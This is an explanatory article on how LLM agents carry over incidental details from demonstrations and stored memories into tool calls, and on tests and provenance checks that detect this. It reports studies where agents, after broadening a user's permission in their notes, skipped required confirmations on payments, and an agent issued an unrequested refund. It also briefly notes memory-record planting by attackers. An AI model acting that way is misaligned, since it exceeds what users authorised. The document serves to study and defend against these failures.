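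The new design had the best average, 59.9%, and scored highest in seven of the nine settings. The two exceptions were both with Gemma. On ScienceWorld, storing runs and rules together scored about two points higher, and on ALFWorld an older method called Reflexion, which stores an agent's written reflections, reached 98.0%.

The design differs from the others in several ways, so Wang and colleagues also tested a version whose only change was to keep the advice for later tasks. This lowered success in all four settings they tried. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, success fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the score without memory. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same benchmark, it fell by only about three points.

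Stored rules can do harm, but it is less clear that errors pass from old rules to new ones. To look for this, Wang and colleagues flagged rules associated with lower success and traced which rules the agent had been using in the runs behind each new rule. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. However, the agent might keep using the same rules on the same hard tasks, which could also produce this pattern, and the researchers don't report how many rules were in each group.

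In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that rewriting is risky. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had it update written lessons after each one, with access to the correct solutions. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one. The solutions were correct, so the drop must have come from the repeated rewriting.

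At Acme, two of the causes they identify could each turn "the Sydney team's buckets go in Sydney" into "buckets go in Sydney". Rewriting a lesson can remove the conditions under which it applies, and a stream of near-identical tasks can produce lessons that fit only those tasks.

Repeatedly rewriting a memory can remove accidental details, such as a copied region, as well as preserve them. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows a memory of moving a remote control in ALFWorld. The memory first included the destination, but later updates reduced the task to an entry in a list, then removed its details altogether. This is a single example from one run.

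Keeping only raw records doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores. Of the 599 notes the agents then wrote, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. The researchers next gave the agents simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing a payment. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, they skipped it 35% to 81% of the time, depending on the model and the type of task. With the raw transcript instead, they still skipped it 10% to 60% of the time. The transcript included no notes that broadened the instruction, so the agents must have interpreted it too broadly when they read it.

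That study concerns permission, but stored information can also change ordinary tool arguments. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's personal preferences and then an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, a user who liked to skim novels needed to validate a large product catalogue, and the agent might choose "quick" validation over "comprehensive". Such memories pushed 38% to 83% of the critical arguments towards a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to maximise this effect, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. They also found that common memory systems often dropped the context of a preference and stored it as a general instruction.

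### Three buckets

We can extend the Acme example to show the whole loop. Suppose the agent saves its successful runs and writes down what it learned from them.

The agent's first task is to create a bucket for Birch, the German customer. It copies the region from the developer's demonstrations, and the command succeeds. The system saves the run, and the agent adds a rule: "Create customer buckets in ap-southeast-2 with the deploy-admin profile."

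A week later, the developer replaces the three demonstrations with better ones. A colleague then asks for a bucket for Linden, a customer in Austria. The agent retrieves the Birch run and the rule, and creates the second bucket in Sydney.

Someone now notices the rule and deletes it. The third request is for Rowan, a customer in Ireland. The agent finds two successful runs for similar customers, both of which created buckets in Sydney, so it infers the rule again and creates a third bucket there. Discarding the rule after each use would not have prevented this, because the two runs would still be in the memory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design allows this to happen.

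The new records add no evidence for the fixed rule, because an agent that copies the region from its examples will produce Sydney records whatever Acme wants. They look like better evidence than the original demonstrations because they cover customers in three countries over several weeks, while the demonstrations covered one afternoon's work on the Sydney systems. A learner that counted each record separately would soon be nearly certain of the rule, even though all three buckets result from a single choice by the developer that had nothing to do with these customers.

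An attacker who planted a record in the agent's memory could exploit the same route.

To break the loop, the system has to treat the saved region as a value from an old task. It could replace the region with a variable before storing the run, or trace the value at run time and find that it came from neither the request nor the configuration.

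## Whom do the copied details fit, and whom do they fail?

Copied details suit users whose circumstances match those of the person who wrote the examples. The region the Acme agent copied was wrong for all three buckets because none of the three customers was in Australia. It would have been right for a customer in Sydney.

This is one meaning of "demographic skew". The phrase can also mean that a model does better for some groups than others because of the people its examples describe. For instance, ten sample biographies of men might make a model worse at judging biographies of women. Researchers have tested this second effect directly, but the evidence on copied circumstances is mostly indirect.

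### The author's country in the user's request

If an American developer writes the examples, an agent that copies their details could enter a British price in dollars, put +1 in front of a London phone number, or schedule a 9 a.m. London call for 9 a.m. in New York, when it is usually 2 p.m. in London. It could force an address with no state into a city, state and ZIP code format, or file Kimura Tsubasa, whose family name is Kimura, under Tsubasa. Most American users would never see these errors.

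An agent can get a date wrong without triggering an error message. Suppose a room-booking tool requires dates in the order year, month, day, and all the demonstrations come from American requests. In one of them, the user writes 02/05/2026 and the tool call contains 2026-02-05. The year-first format is a convention, but reading the user's first number as the month is a coincidental regularity. If two users now ask for a room on 03/04/2026, an agent that follows the demonstrations books March 4 for both, which is the wrong day for anyone who writes the day first.

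| User | Date the user means | Date the agent sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | March 4 | 2026-03-04 | Correct |
| British | 3 April | 2026-03-04 | 30 days too early |

If the agent reads dates month first, a British request for 25/04/2026 would expose the problem, since there is no 25th month. The agent can misread a date only if the day is 12 or lower, which is true of 144 dates a year (12 in each month). On 12 of these, such as 04/04, both readings agree. The other 132, or 36% of the year, lead to a valid booking on the wrong day.

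The developer's own tests would probably miss this. An American who writes a test request for 03/04/2026 will list March 4 as the right answer. The rules "the month comes first" and "follow the user's own date order" give the same answer on every such test, so an agent passes by following either one. Tests on real requests could miss it too. If 5% of users are British and the agent misreads 36% of their dates, the overall error rate is only 1.8%.

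Published benchmarks have a similar weakness. τ-Bench, the source of the simulated shop in Patel and colleagues' experiments, uses American names and addresses, prices in dollars, and Eastern time. An earlier extension to five other languages relied mainly on machine translation, so some users spoke a Southeast Asian language but still had American addresses and currency. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) replaced these details with Japanese ones and also tested a version of the shop that was only machine-translated. In the tests of GLM-5.2, a language model reviewed the failures and attributed those in 54 of 342 machine-translated runs to the test itself, compared with 4 runs in the fully adapted version. The main reason was that the tools still required English arguments although their descriptions were in Japanese. Lookups also failed because some customers' names were in English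 in the database but in Japanese script in the conversation.

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about dates and times, lists the over-representation of certain time zones and calendar conventions as a possible bias. Its synthetic training and test sets come from the same generators, so a model could learn patterns specific to those generators and score well because the test contains them too.

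### American answers without American examples

An American value in a tool call need not come from the demonstrations. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the national emergency number, in 12 languages and without naming a country. For the 11 languages other than English, they measured how much the answers leaned towards the United States:

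bias = (share of responses that include the US answer) − (share expected from the correct local answers).

The second term is needed because some countries have the same answer as the United States. Indonesia's legal drinking age, for example, is also 21. On average, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%, which gives a bias of 0.24.

The models saw no examples in this test, so the bias is their default. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) similarly found that when the prompt did not specify a currency, models gave financial figures in US dollars about 80% of the time. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) cites a report of accountants who had to correct AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians.

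A chatbot can hedge by giving answers for several countries. In Mor-Lan and colleagues' test, 17.5% of responses gave the right local answer and added the American one. But a date or currency argument in a tool call usually takes only one value, so an agent has to choose one or ask the user.

American examples may reinforce the model's default for a British user, whereas the default counteracts British examples given to an American user's agent. Copied details may therefore harm British users more than American ones, even if both sets of examples are equally narrow. Mor-Lan and colleagues used examples in a separate comparison of models with and without instruction training, but chose neutral ones, such as arithmetic, to avoid priming the models toward a region. They did not measure the effect of examples from one country.

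### The people in the demonstrations

Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, tested whether the choice of demonstrations affects groups differently. They used 12 models from seven families: OpenAI's davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, and versions of LLaMA, Llama 2, Alpaca, UL2 and Flan-UL2. All are now outdated. The models had three tasks:

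- name the occupation of the person in a biography, with a comparison between women and men
- judge whether a tweet is happy or sad, with a comparison between African-American English and Standard American English
- judge whether a post is offensive, with a comparison between the racial groups that the posts target

The fairness measure starts from recall, the share of items with a given correct label that the model labels correctly. If *Rᵢ* is the recall for group *i*, then

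fairness = 1 − max(*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*),

where the maximum is over all pairs of groups. A model that recognises 90% of the male dentists and 80% of the female ones scores 0.9 for that label. The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines recall with the share of the model's labels that are correct.

Each prompt contained either zero or ten demonstrations. The table shows averages over the 12 models, with performance first and fairness second, both on a scale of 0 to 100.

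| Demonstrations | Offensive posts | Biographies | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46, 87 | 39, 95 | 40, 97 |
| Random | 50, 79 | 66, 88 | 43, 97 |
| Most similar to the test item | 52, 78 | 62, 91 | 51, 98 |
| Varied in meaning | 46, 77 | 66, 88 | 44, 97 |
| Same group as the test item | 49, 80 | 66, 89 | 43, 95 |
| Balanced between groups | 51, 82 | 64, 90 | 43, 97 |

Adding random demonstrations improved performance in about 70% of cases but made fairness worse in about 60%. Compared with random selection, balancing the demonstrations between groups raised average fairness by three points for offensive posts and one point for biographies, but made no real difference for tweets. Similar demonstrations gave the best overall combination of performance and fairness, though not in every setting.

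Aguirre and colleagues expected demonstrations from the same group as the test item to help, but they rated choosing them the least successful strategy overall. The averages support that rating less clearly, since the strategy was slightly fairer than random selection on two of the three tasks. Within the same group, choosing varied demonstrations often improved both performance and fairness, while choosing the most similar ones often sharply reduced performance.

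The high fairness scores without demonstrations are partly misleading because the averages include models that did worse than random guessing, and a model that performs equally badly for everyone gets a perfect fairness score. In one setting, adding each person's gender to the prompt raised Alpaca-13B's performance on biographies from 2 to 80 but lowered its fairness from 100 to 81.

Even the better models reacted in opposite ways to random demonstrations. On offensive posts, these demonstrations lowered davinci-003's fairness from 85 to 74 but raised Flan-UL2's from 71 to 84. So the study shows that demonstrations can affect groups differently, but it doesn't give a reliable rule for choosing them. It also didn't test the condition most like the Acme case, in which a woman's biography is deliberately paired with ten examples about men.

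### Balanced examples and a trained prefix

*The Silent Amplifier* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a model's bias depends on which examples its prompt contains. The models, mostly older ones with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, had to identify the emotion in sentences about people whose names or pronouns suggest a gender or race. The researchers repeated the test with different random selections of examples and compared the results with those from prompts without examples.

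For several models, the worst selection of examples produced more bias than the worst result without examples. In one case, OPT-6.7B correctly identified sadness in 88% of the sentences about women but only 42% of those about men. It mistook most of the men's sadness for fear. Without examples, the figures were 52% for women and 68% for men. This was an extreme case, since OPT-6.7B had the largest gap in recall of any model in the main comparison.

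As a remedy, the researchers trained a bias-aware embedding, a short sequence of numerical inputs placed before the prompt, while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training pulls together the model's internal representations of sentences that express the same emotion about different groups, and pushes apart those that express different emotions about the same group. A second goal of the training is to preserve accuracy.

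The table gives results for OPT-6.7B. The gap is the largest difference in recall between women and men for any emotion, in percentage points. "Statistical selection" is a method that weighs two properties of the examples at once.

| Examples | Accuracy | Average gap | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 18 | 47 |
| Gender-balanced | 80% | 17 | 33 |
| Random, with embedding | 78% | 15 | 32 |
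| Statistical selection | 87% | 14 | 27 |
| Statistical selection, with embedding | 87% | 12 | 25 |

Balancing the examples hardly changed the average gap, although it made the worst case less severe. The embedding helped, but better selection alone helped more and also raised accuracy. Training an embedding requires access to the model's internals, which developers using a commercial model usually lack.

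Other recent work also focuses on how examples are selected. *SMITE* (2025) proposes an algorithm that searches for examples that are good for both accuracy and fairness. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) studies selection for medical images and warns that random selection may amplify demographic imbalance. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tests eight prompt-based methods on GPT-4o-mini, including one that relabels some demonstrations to show more favourable outcomes for a disadvantaged group. In all these studies, as in Si and colleagues' inconclusive comparison of toxicity with race and religion, models predict labels rather than acting as agents that fill in a tool's arguments.

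### When only the name changes

A name in a prompt can change a model's answer even when the prompt contains no examples. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked models for advice about a named person, such as what to offer for a bicycle or what starting salary to propose. They combined 42 prompts with 40 names and repeated each combination 100 times. Names associated with Black women led to the least favourable answers overall. When the prompt included a relevant number, such as the bicycle's estimated value, the differences disappeared in most scenarios.

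The user's own name can also change the answer. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed requests to OpenAI's models with different stored user names. One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT gave a different mix of the two to a user called Ashley than to one called Anthony. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference disappeared. Across ordinary requests, fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs showed a harmful gender stereotype, and the quality of the answers did not differ significantly.

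In that request, "ece" is like a missing argument because the wording doesn't settle its meaning, so the name can influence the interpretation. A name effect gives different values to people in the same circumstances, whereas carry-over gives the same value to people in different circumstances. Acme's agent would put Birch's invoices in Sydney whatever the colleague's name was, so removing names from the request would not help.

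Newer studies disagree on which names put people at a disadvantage. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, had four models make 7,909 decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients whose profiles differed only in the name. Some groups consistently scored higher than others in 4 of 34 comparisons, and all four were in hiring. The gaps were only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, and names associated with white men scored lowest each time. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether the model rated or ranked the applicants mattered about as much as the names.

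The method of signalling a group also matters. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, explicit labels and earlier conversations with people from a group. The earlier conversations somewhat resemble demonstrations because they contain past requests and responses, but they represent the current user's own history, while demonstrations usually come from someone else.

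*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports that giving the agents themselves demographic personas with no bearing on the task lowered their performance by up to 26.2%. This again shows that irrelevant context can affect an agent's actions, though a persona assigns the agent an identity rather than showing it what to do, as a demonstration does.

### A two-way test of locale

No published study seems to have measured whether demonstrations make an agent's tool arguments less accurate for some groups. Morla and colleagues say they cannot measure differences in tool content because their agents could say they wanted more information but never ran a tool. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) does examine arguments. It requires free-text values from the user to stay in the user's language unless the tool specifies another, and notes that standard scores miss violations.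 But an agent can use the wrong language even without demonstrations.

The skew in agents' actions is therefore an inference from reports of agents that copied a path or a date, and from the fact that a locale detail, such as a date order, suits some users and not others. An agent that copies such a detail will almost inevitably make more errors for some users than for others. How often agents do this is unknown.

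A direct test would vary the demonstrations' locale and the user's locale independently. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) already provides part of what this test needs. It has 1,600 tasks for users in eight cultures, including American and British, with suitable names, dates, currencies and documents. All nine models tested did best in English and worst in Chinese. But every agent received the same prompts, so the results can't show what changing the demonstrations would do.

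For the room-booking agent, researchers would write one set of demonstrations with American details and another with British details, keeping everything else the same. Each set would go to agents working for American and for British users, and a third group of agents would get no demonstrations. The results might look like this, though the numbers are invented:

| Demonstrations | Errors for American users | Errors for British users |
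|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% |
| American | 1% | 30% |
| British | 15% | 3% |

Write *e*(*d*, *u*) for the error rate with demonstrations from country *d* and a user from country *u*. The average cost of a mismatch is

½ [*e*(US, UK) + *e*(UK, US) − *e*(US, US) − *e*(UK, UK)] = ½ (30 + 15 − 1 − 3) = 20.5 percentage points.

British users had a 20% error rate even without demonstrations (first row), because of the model's default. American demonstrations raised that rate by 10 points, and British demonstrations lowered it by 17. Someone who tested only American demonstrations would find error rates of 1% for American users and 30% for British users, and might attribute the whole difference to the demonstrations.

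The agent also needs a way to know the user's locale, such as a profile setting. Otherwise 03/04/2026 is ambiguous, and the best action is to ask. Researchers should keep the users' names constant to rule out name effects, and check the date in each call, because a booking on the wrong day still succeeds. Requests with days above 12 would serve as a control, because they can be read only one way.

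Chance differences are easier to mistake for skew when more than two countries are compared. Even if locale has no effect, the gap between the highest and lowest of six noisy scores averages about 2.25 times the gap between two. Morla and colleagues found that an early draft of their paper had compared the gap across six groups with the gap between two runs and reported the result as substantial bias.

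## How can a copied detail be detected?

In a test like the one with American and British dates, the researchers know the right answer to every request. In everyday use, nobody checks each argument, and a copied value gives little sign that anything is wrong. The command that put the Birch invoices in Sydney was valid, and AWS reported success. If the agent then told the colleague that the bucket was ready, it was telling the truth. A tool call doesn't record where a value came from, and few developers have server logs like the ones that revealed the browsing habit at wshoffner.dev.

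Asking the agent to explain itself helps only a little. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes a system that makes a coding agent state the reason for each command and its type. The system also compares the files before and after, so it catches an agent that changes a file in a supposedly read-only step. But the agent could truthfully give "create a bucket for Birch's invoices" as its reason for the Sydney command, and the file comparison would find nothing wrong. *TRACE* (2026) works backwards from a wrong result through the agent's written reasoning, where the agent often names its sources. This fails if the agent never mentions the copied value there. For example, the reasoning models that Chua and Evans tested usually didn't acknowledge the black square that had changed their answers.

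### Errors that agents don't correct

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, tested whether agents recover from a faulty call. They took recorded runs from ToolBench, a set of tasks with online tools, and cut each run off partway. They then added a faulty step, such as a call to the wrong tool or one with a wrong argument value, and let the agent continue. The table shows by how many percentage points the share of completed tasks fell.

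| Model | After a wrong tool | After a wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 4.7 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.1 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| InternLM2.5, 7B | 7.5 | 23.3 |
| InternLM2.5, 20B | 4.6 | 20.3 |

Wrong values hurt performance more than wrong tools did in every model except the smaller Llama, or eight of the nine. The average loss was 11.7 points after a wrong value and 5.2 after a wrong tool. The larger Qwen model recovered almost completely from wrong tools, but it recovered from wrong values hardly better than the smaller Qwen did.

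Xiong and colleagues explain that agents tend to "blindly trust" the response to a call with a wrong value. This makes sense for the Birch bucket, because AWS's response looks the same whether the bucket is in the right region or the wrong one. A wrong tool, by contrast, often returns something that doesn't fit the task. The models they tested are now outdated, and the researchers planted the errors, so the results don't show how often agents make them.

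### The swap test

The most direct way to find out whether an agent copies a detail is to change the detail in the demonstrations and see whether the agent's calls change too. For the region in the Acme prompt, the test has five steps:

1. Take the shared value *v*, which is ap-southeast-2 (Sydney), and choose an equally valid replacement *w*, such as ca-central-1 (Canada).
2. Write requests that leave the region open, like the one for the Birch bucket. Set the test machine's configuration to a third region, such as Frankfurt.
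3. Make a second set of demonstrations with *w* wherever the first has *v*, including in comments and tool results. Change nothing else.
4. Run the agent on every request with the first set, with the second set and with no demonstrations. Use a stand-in for AWS that records the commands without carrying them out.
5. In each condition, count the runs in which the agent's first bucket command uses *v*.

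Without the third region, a copied answer could pass for a correct one. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a benchmark on data from physics experiments, reports that models sometimes repeated the answers from their examples. For this reason, none of its test questions has the same answer as an example. Step 5 counts only the first command because the agent could copy the region in a later command from its own earlier one.

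Suppose the developer does 100 runs in each condition. The following results are invented:

| Demonstrations | Sydney | Canada | Frankfurt, written out | No region flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show Sydney (*v*) | 62 | 1 | 20 | 17 |
| Show Canada (*w*) | 4 | 59 | 19 | 18 |
| None | 5 | 2 | 11 | 82 |

The carry-over rate is the share of calls that use *v* when the demonstrations show *v*, minus the share that use *v* when they show *w*:

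62% − 4% = 58 percentage points.

The last row gives the model default: without demonstrations, the agent chooses Sydney 5% of the time.

Comparing the first row with the last doesn't isolate the effect of the region, because removing the demonstrations also shortens the prompt and takes away every example of a region flag. The agent writes a flag in 83 or 82 of 100 runs with demonstrations, depending on the set, but in only 18 without them. This difference suggests that the agent also copies the habit of filling an optional argument. The region swap can't detect that habit because both sets of demonstrations include the flag. A second swap, between demonstrations with and without the flag, would measure it.

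The comparison with *w* is also more informative when *v* is a popular default. Suppose the agent's counts for us-east-1 are 95 when the demonstrations show that region, 30 when they show another region, and 70 when there are no demonstrations. The carry-over rate is 65 points, because demonstrations of us-east-1 raise its use by 25 points over the default and demonstrations of another region lower it by 40. Comparing only the runs with and without the original demonstrations would give 25 points and make the agent look much less suggestible than it is.

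### How certain is the result?

If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between 62% and 4% is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 100) = 0.052.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 48 to 68 points.

The runs are probably not independent, though. If the developer wrote 20 requests and ran each five times, the five runs of one request will tend to agree. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) handles the same problem by averaging the five runs of each case before comparing methods. The developer can likewise calculate a carry-over rate for each request and treat the 20 rates as the data. If their standard deviation is 35 points, the standard error is 35 / √20 = 7.8 points, and the interval widens to 42 to 74 points.

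A small effect takes many more runs to detect than a large one like this. If the counts were 9 and 4 instead of 62 and 4, the interval would run from −2 to 12 points and include zero. Narrowing it to 2 points on either side of the estimate would take nearly 1,200 independent runs per condition. The extra runs may be worthwhile, because an agent that puts the data of one customer in 20 on the wrong continent is still a serious problem.

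### Which demonstration is responsible?

The swap test changes all the demonstrations together. To find out which one matters, the developer can remove them one at a time. If removing the third command cuts Sydney calls from 62% to 30%, and removing either of the others changes almost nothing, the agent is mostly following the third. Moving that command to the top would then show whether its content or its position explains the effect.

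The demonstrations may still be the cause even if removing any one of them changes nothing, because the remaining two also show Sydney. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar kind of masking in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. They wrote or adapted 450 tasks whose context mixed sources that were allowed to determine the agent's next action with sources that weren't, such as old memories and untrusted notes. They then removed one piece of valid evidence at a time. In 2.4% of comparisons, the agent was right with the full context, wrong without the valid evidence, and right again when the competing unauthorised material was also removed, which shows that the valid evidence had been masking that material's effect.

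An agent that normally reads the machine's configuration could have a carry-over rate near zero but still copy Sydney when the configuration command fails, so the developer should run the swap test both with and without access to the configuration. To get around masking, Liao and colleagues also scored the models on every subset of eight pieces of context, or 256 combinations per task. Testing every subset of three demonstrations takes only eight combinations.

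Their main test is the most similar published test to the swap test, but it changed the label on a statement instead of a value. Each sentence appeared once labelled as trusted and current, and once as untrusted and external. Changing the label changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases when the sentence conflicted with the right action, and in 1.7% when the sentence supported it. Even with the untrusted label, conflicting sentences made the right answer less likely. A note such as "the region is only an example" might therefore weaken carry-over without stopping it. The test used open models, mostly with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

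### Context attribution

Context attribution estimates how much each part of the context contributed to one particular action. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, do this in two stages. They first reveal the agent's history to the model piece by piece and note which pieces sharply raise the probability of the action. Within those pieces, they give each sentence *s* two scores. If *a* is the action and *C* the context up to that point, the scores are

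Drop(*s*) = log *p*(*a* | *C*) − log *p*(*a* | *C* without *s*)

Hold(*s*) = log *p*(*a* | *s* alone) − log *p*(*a* | *C*).

Drop is high if the action depends on the sentence, and Hold is high if the sentence alone is enough to produce the action. The researchers add the two together.

Hold helps when several demonstrations repeat the same detail. Suppose the agent's Sydney command has a probability of 0.62 with all three demonstrations, 0.60 with any two of them, 0.40 with one alone, and 0.05 with an unrelated sentence alone. Each demonstration has a Drop of only 0.03, which makes each seem unimportant. But each has a Hold of −0.44, compared with −2.52 for the unrelated sentence, so Hold correctly singles out the demonstrations.

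One of the eight cases that Qian and colleagues built resembles carry-over from stored runs. A customer asks about a delayed delivery, and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. A method that looks for errors would not find one, because the call succeeds and the customer may be pleased. The attribution traced the refund to a memory of earlier refunds that had received high scores.

Eight constructed cases with one model, Llama-3.1-70B, demonstrate the method but don't measure its accuracy. The method also needs the probability of an exact command, which many commercial models don't provide. With such a model, a developer can estimate the probability by running the agent many times and counting how often it issues the command, as in the swap test.

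### Tracing where each value came from

The swap test describes an agent's behaviour on average, before anyone relies on it. Argument provenance applies to a single call. It is a record of whether each value came from the request, the configuration, a tool result, a demonstration or none of these. The simplest version searches these sources for the value and flags anything that appears only in the demonstrations. For the Birch command with carry-over, the search would give these results:

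| Part of the command | Where it appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `birch-invoices` | Request | Accept |
| `acme-prod-` | Demonstrations only | Flag |
| `ap-southeast-2` | Demonstrations only | Flag |
| `deploy-admin` | Demonstrations, and perhaps the machine's list of profiles | Unclear |

A flag doesn't prove copying. In the invented swap test, the search would flag all 62 Sydney calls, but about four of them would probably have used Sydney even with different demonstrations.

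*AgentLTL* (2026) uses a text search, which takes little compute, to check whether the identifiers, file paths and numbers in an agent's final answer appeared in any tool output. But this check can miss a copied detail such as the profile in the table. If the machine has a profile called deploy-admin and the agent has listed the profiles, the name appears in a tool result, so the search accepts it even if it's the wrong profile for the task. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) addresses this with a system called AuthorityFlow, which lists the facts needed to arrive at a value and looks for evidence of each one. Here it would need evidence that this task should use deploy-admin, which a list of profiles doesn't provide.

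The agent's own calls can also hide a value's origin. Suppose the agent creates a bucket in Sydney, the tool's response repeats the region, and the agent copies it from there into its next call. A search would now find Sydney in a tool result. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records a link from every source to the arguments it supplied, so a reviewer could trace Sydney back to the first call, whose region came from neither the request nor any tool. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also recommends connecting sources, arguments, outputs and later uses in one chain.

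ProvenanceGuard comes close to what detecting a copied detail requires. Before a call that would change something, a language model checks whether each value follows from the user's request or earlier tool results. Demonstrations don't count as evidence, so a region that appears only in a demonstration should fail the check. Values don't have to match the evidence exactly. For example, a payment of $1,700 can follow from two months' rent at $850. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt. The guard then checks whether the context would support a different action equally well, without showing the model the proposed action.

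The researchers compared the guard with a single prompt that asked a model to judge the whole action. Averaged over ten models, the guard let through 1.8% of bad runs on tasks with unclear requests, versus 42.9% for the prompt, and 17.3% versus 32.1% on WorkBench, the simulated office. It also stopped fewer successful WorkBench runs, 12.8% versus 30.5%.

Even a rate of 12.8% can produce many false alarms when bad actions are rare. If 20 of every 1,000 tasks contained a bad action, a guard with the WorkBench rates would stop about 17 of them along with 125 successful tasks, so only 12% of its alarms would be for bad actions. Some of the other alarms might still be useful because, as She and colleagues point out, an agent can match the expected answer by guessing at an unclear request. The researchers didn't test the guard on values copied from demonstrations.

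Most systems for tracking data through agents are meant to stop attackers, and this affects which sources they trust. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, which gives each argument a role, such as target, credential or content, and limits the sources that may fill it. A web page may supply the text of an email but not its recipient. But a developer's demonstrations are part of the trusted prompt, so a system like this would probably accept `deploy-admin` from them. To detect carry-over, it would need a separate label for demonstrations.

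Automatic tracing also makes mistakes. On 20 real tools, PACT correctly identified an argument's source 77.4% of the time. If errors were independent, it would get every source right in 36% of calls with four arguments.

### False alarms and misses

Conventions cause false alarms because they too may appear only in the demonstrations. If Acme's security team requires the prefix `acme-prod-`, the check flags a correct bucket name. In the simulated shop, it could flag the "#" that the agent adds whenever a user types an order number without one. The check can't distinguish a convention from a coincidence, for the same reason that the agent can't, so the developer has to supply a list of known conventions, ideally from documentation. Before the agent runs, the developer can also list the values that all the demonstrations share, to see which ones to watch for.

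An exact search misses copied values that the agent has transformed. An agent that has picked up Sydney from its demonstrations might write the time zone `Australia/Sydney`, the currency code AUD, or `ap-southeast-2a`, the name of one group of data centres within the Sydney region. An exact search for `ap-southeast-2` would not match any of these to the demonstrations, so at best it would classify them as invented values.

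The room-booking agent's mistake is even harder to catch. It turns the British user's 03/04/2026 into 2026-03-04. Every digit comes from the request, so tracing the value to its source won't reveal that the agent copied the rule for reading dates month first. The swap test would reveal it if dates were read month first in one set of demonstrations and day first in the other. Tracing also can't detect a copied strategy, such as never checking the configuration, because there is no argument to trace.

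### When a language model checks the values

Developers could also ask a second model, called a judge, whether each argument is right. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a weakness that matters for carry-over. They rewrote 257 requests so that the correct value appeared only in a list of eight items from an earlier tool call. The judges saw the first 1,000 characters of the list, as they might in a real system that shortens long outputs. The researchers measured how reliably the judges scored correct values above wrong ones, on a scale where 100 means perfect ranking and 50 means chance.

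The four judges scored between 92 and 100 when the correct item was near the top of the list, but between 40 and 49 when it was past the cut-off. They tended to rate a visible wrong value above a correct one they couldn't see. A judge that reads the Acme prompt but not the machine's configuration is in the same position, because it sees Sydney three times and never sees Frankfurt.

Judges also reject correct values that the request doesn't mention. In a wider comparison, the seven judges accepted a correct default from the tool's definition 14 to 51 percentage points less often than a correct value visible in the request. They could read the default in the definition, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

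Ma and colleagues had another model read the full history and write down the expected value, without seeing the agent's proposed value, before the judge scored the proposal. This raised all four scores on the hardest version of the test to between 98 and nearly 100. A version of the model that saw the proposal endorsed a wrong one up to six times as often.

The researchers then replaced the correct value in these notes with a wrong one. On the two benchmarks with errors from real models, the judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. If the note-writing model reads the Acme demonstrations and copies Sydney itself, the judge will probably approve the agent's Sydney command. It would be safer to give the note-writing model the request, the configuration and the tool results, but not the demonstrations. The language models among the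 judges had at most 27 billion parameters, and larger commercial models might do better.

### Checking a call against the real environment

Some copied values are wrong because they refer to something that doesn't exist, and ordinary software can find these without a language model. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. It intercepts each action and works out what must be true for the action to succeed, such as that a file exists or that a Python module contains a certain function. It then inspects the project without changing anything. If a condition is definitely false, StateMirror warns the agent and names the condition. If it can't determine whether a condition is true, it lets the action go ahead.

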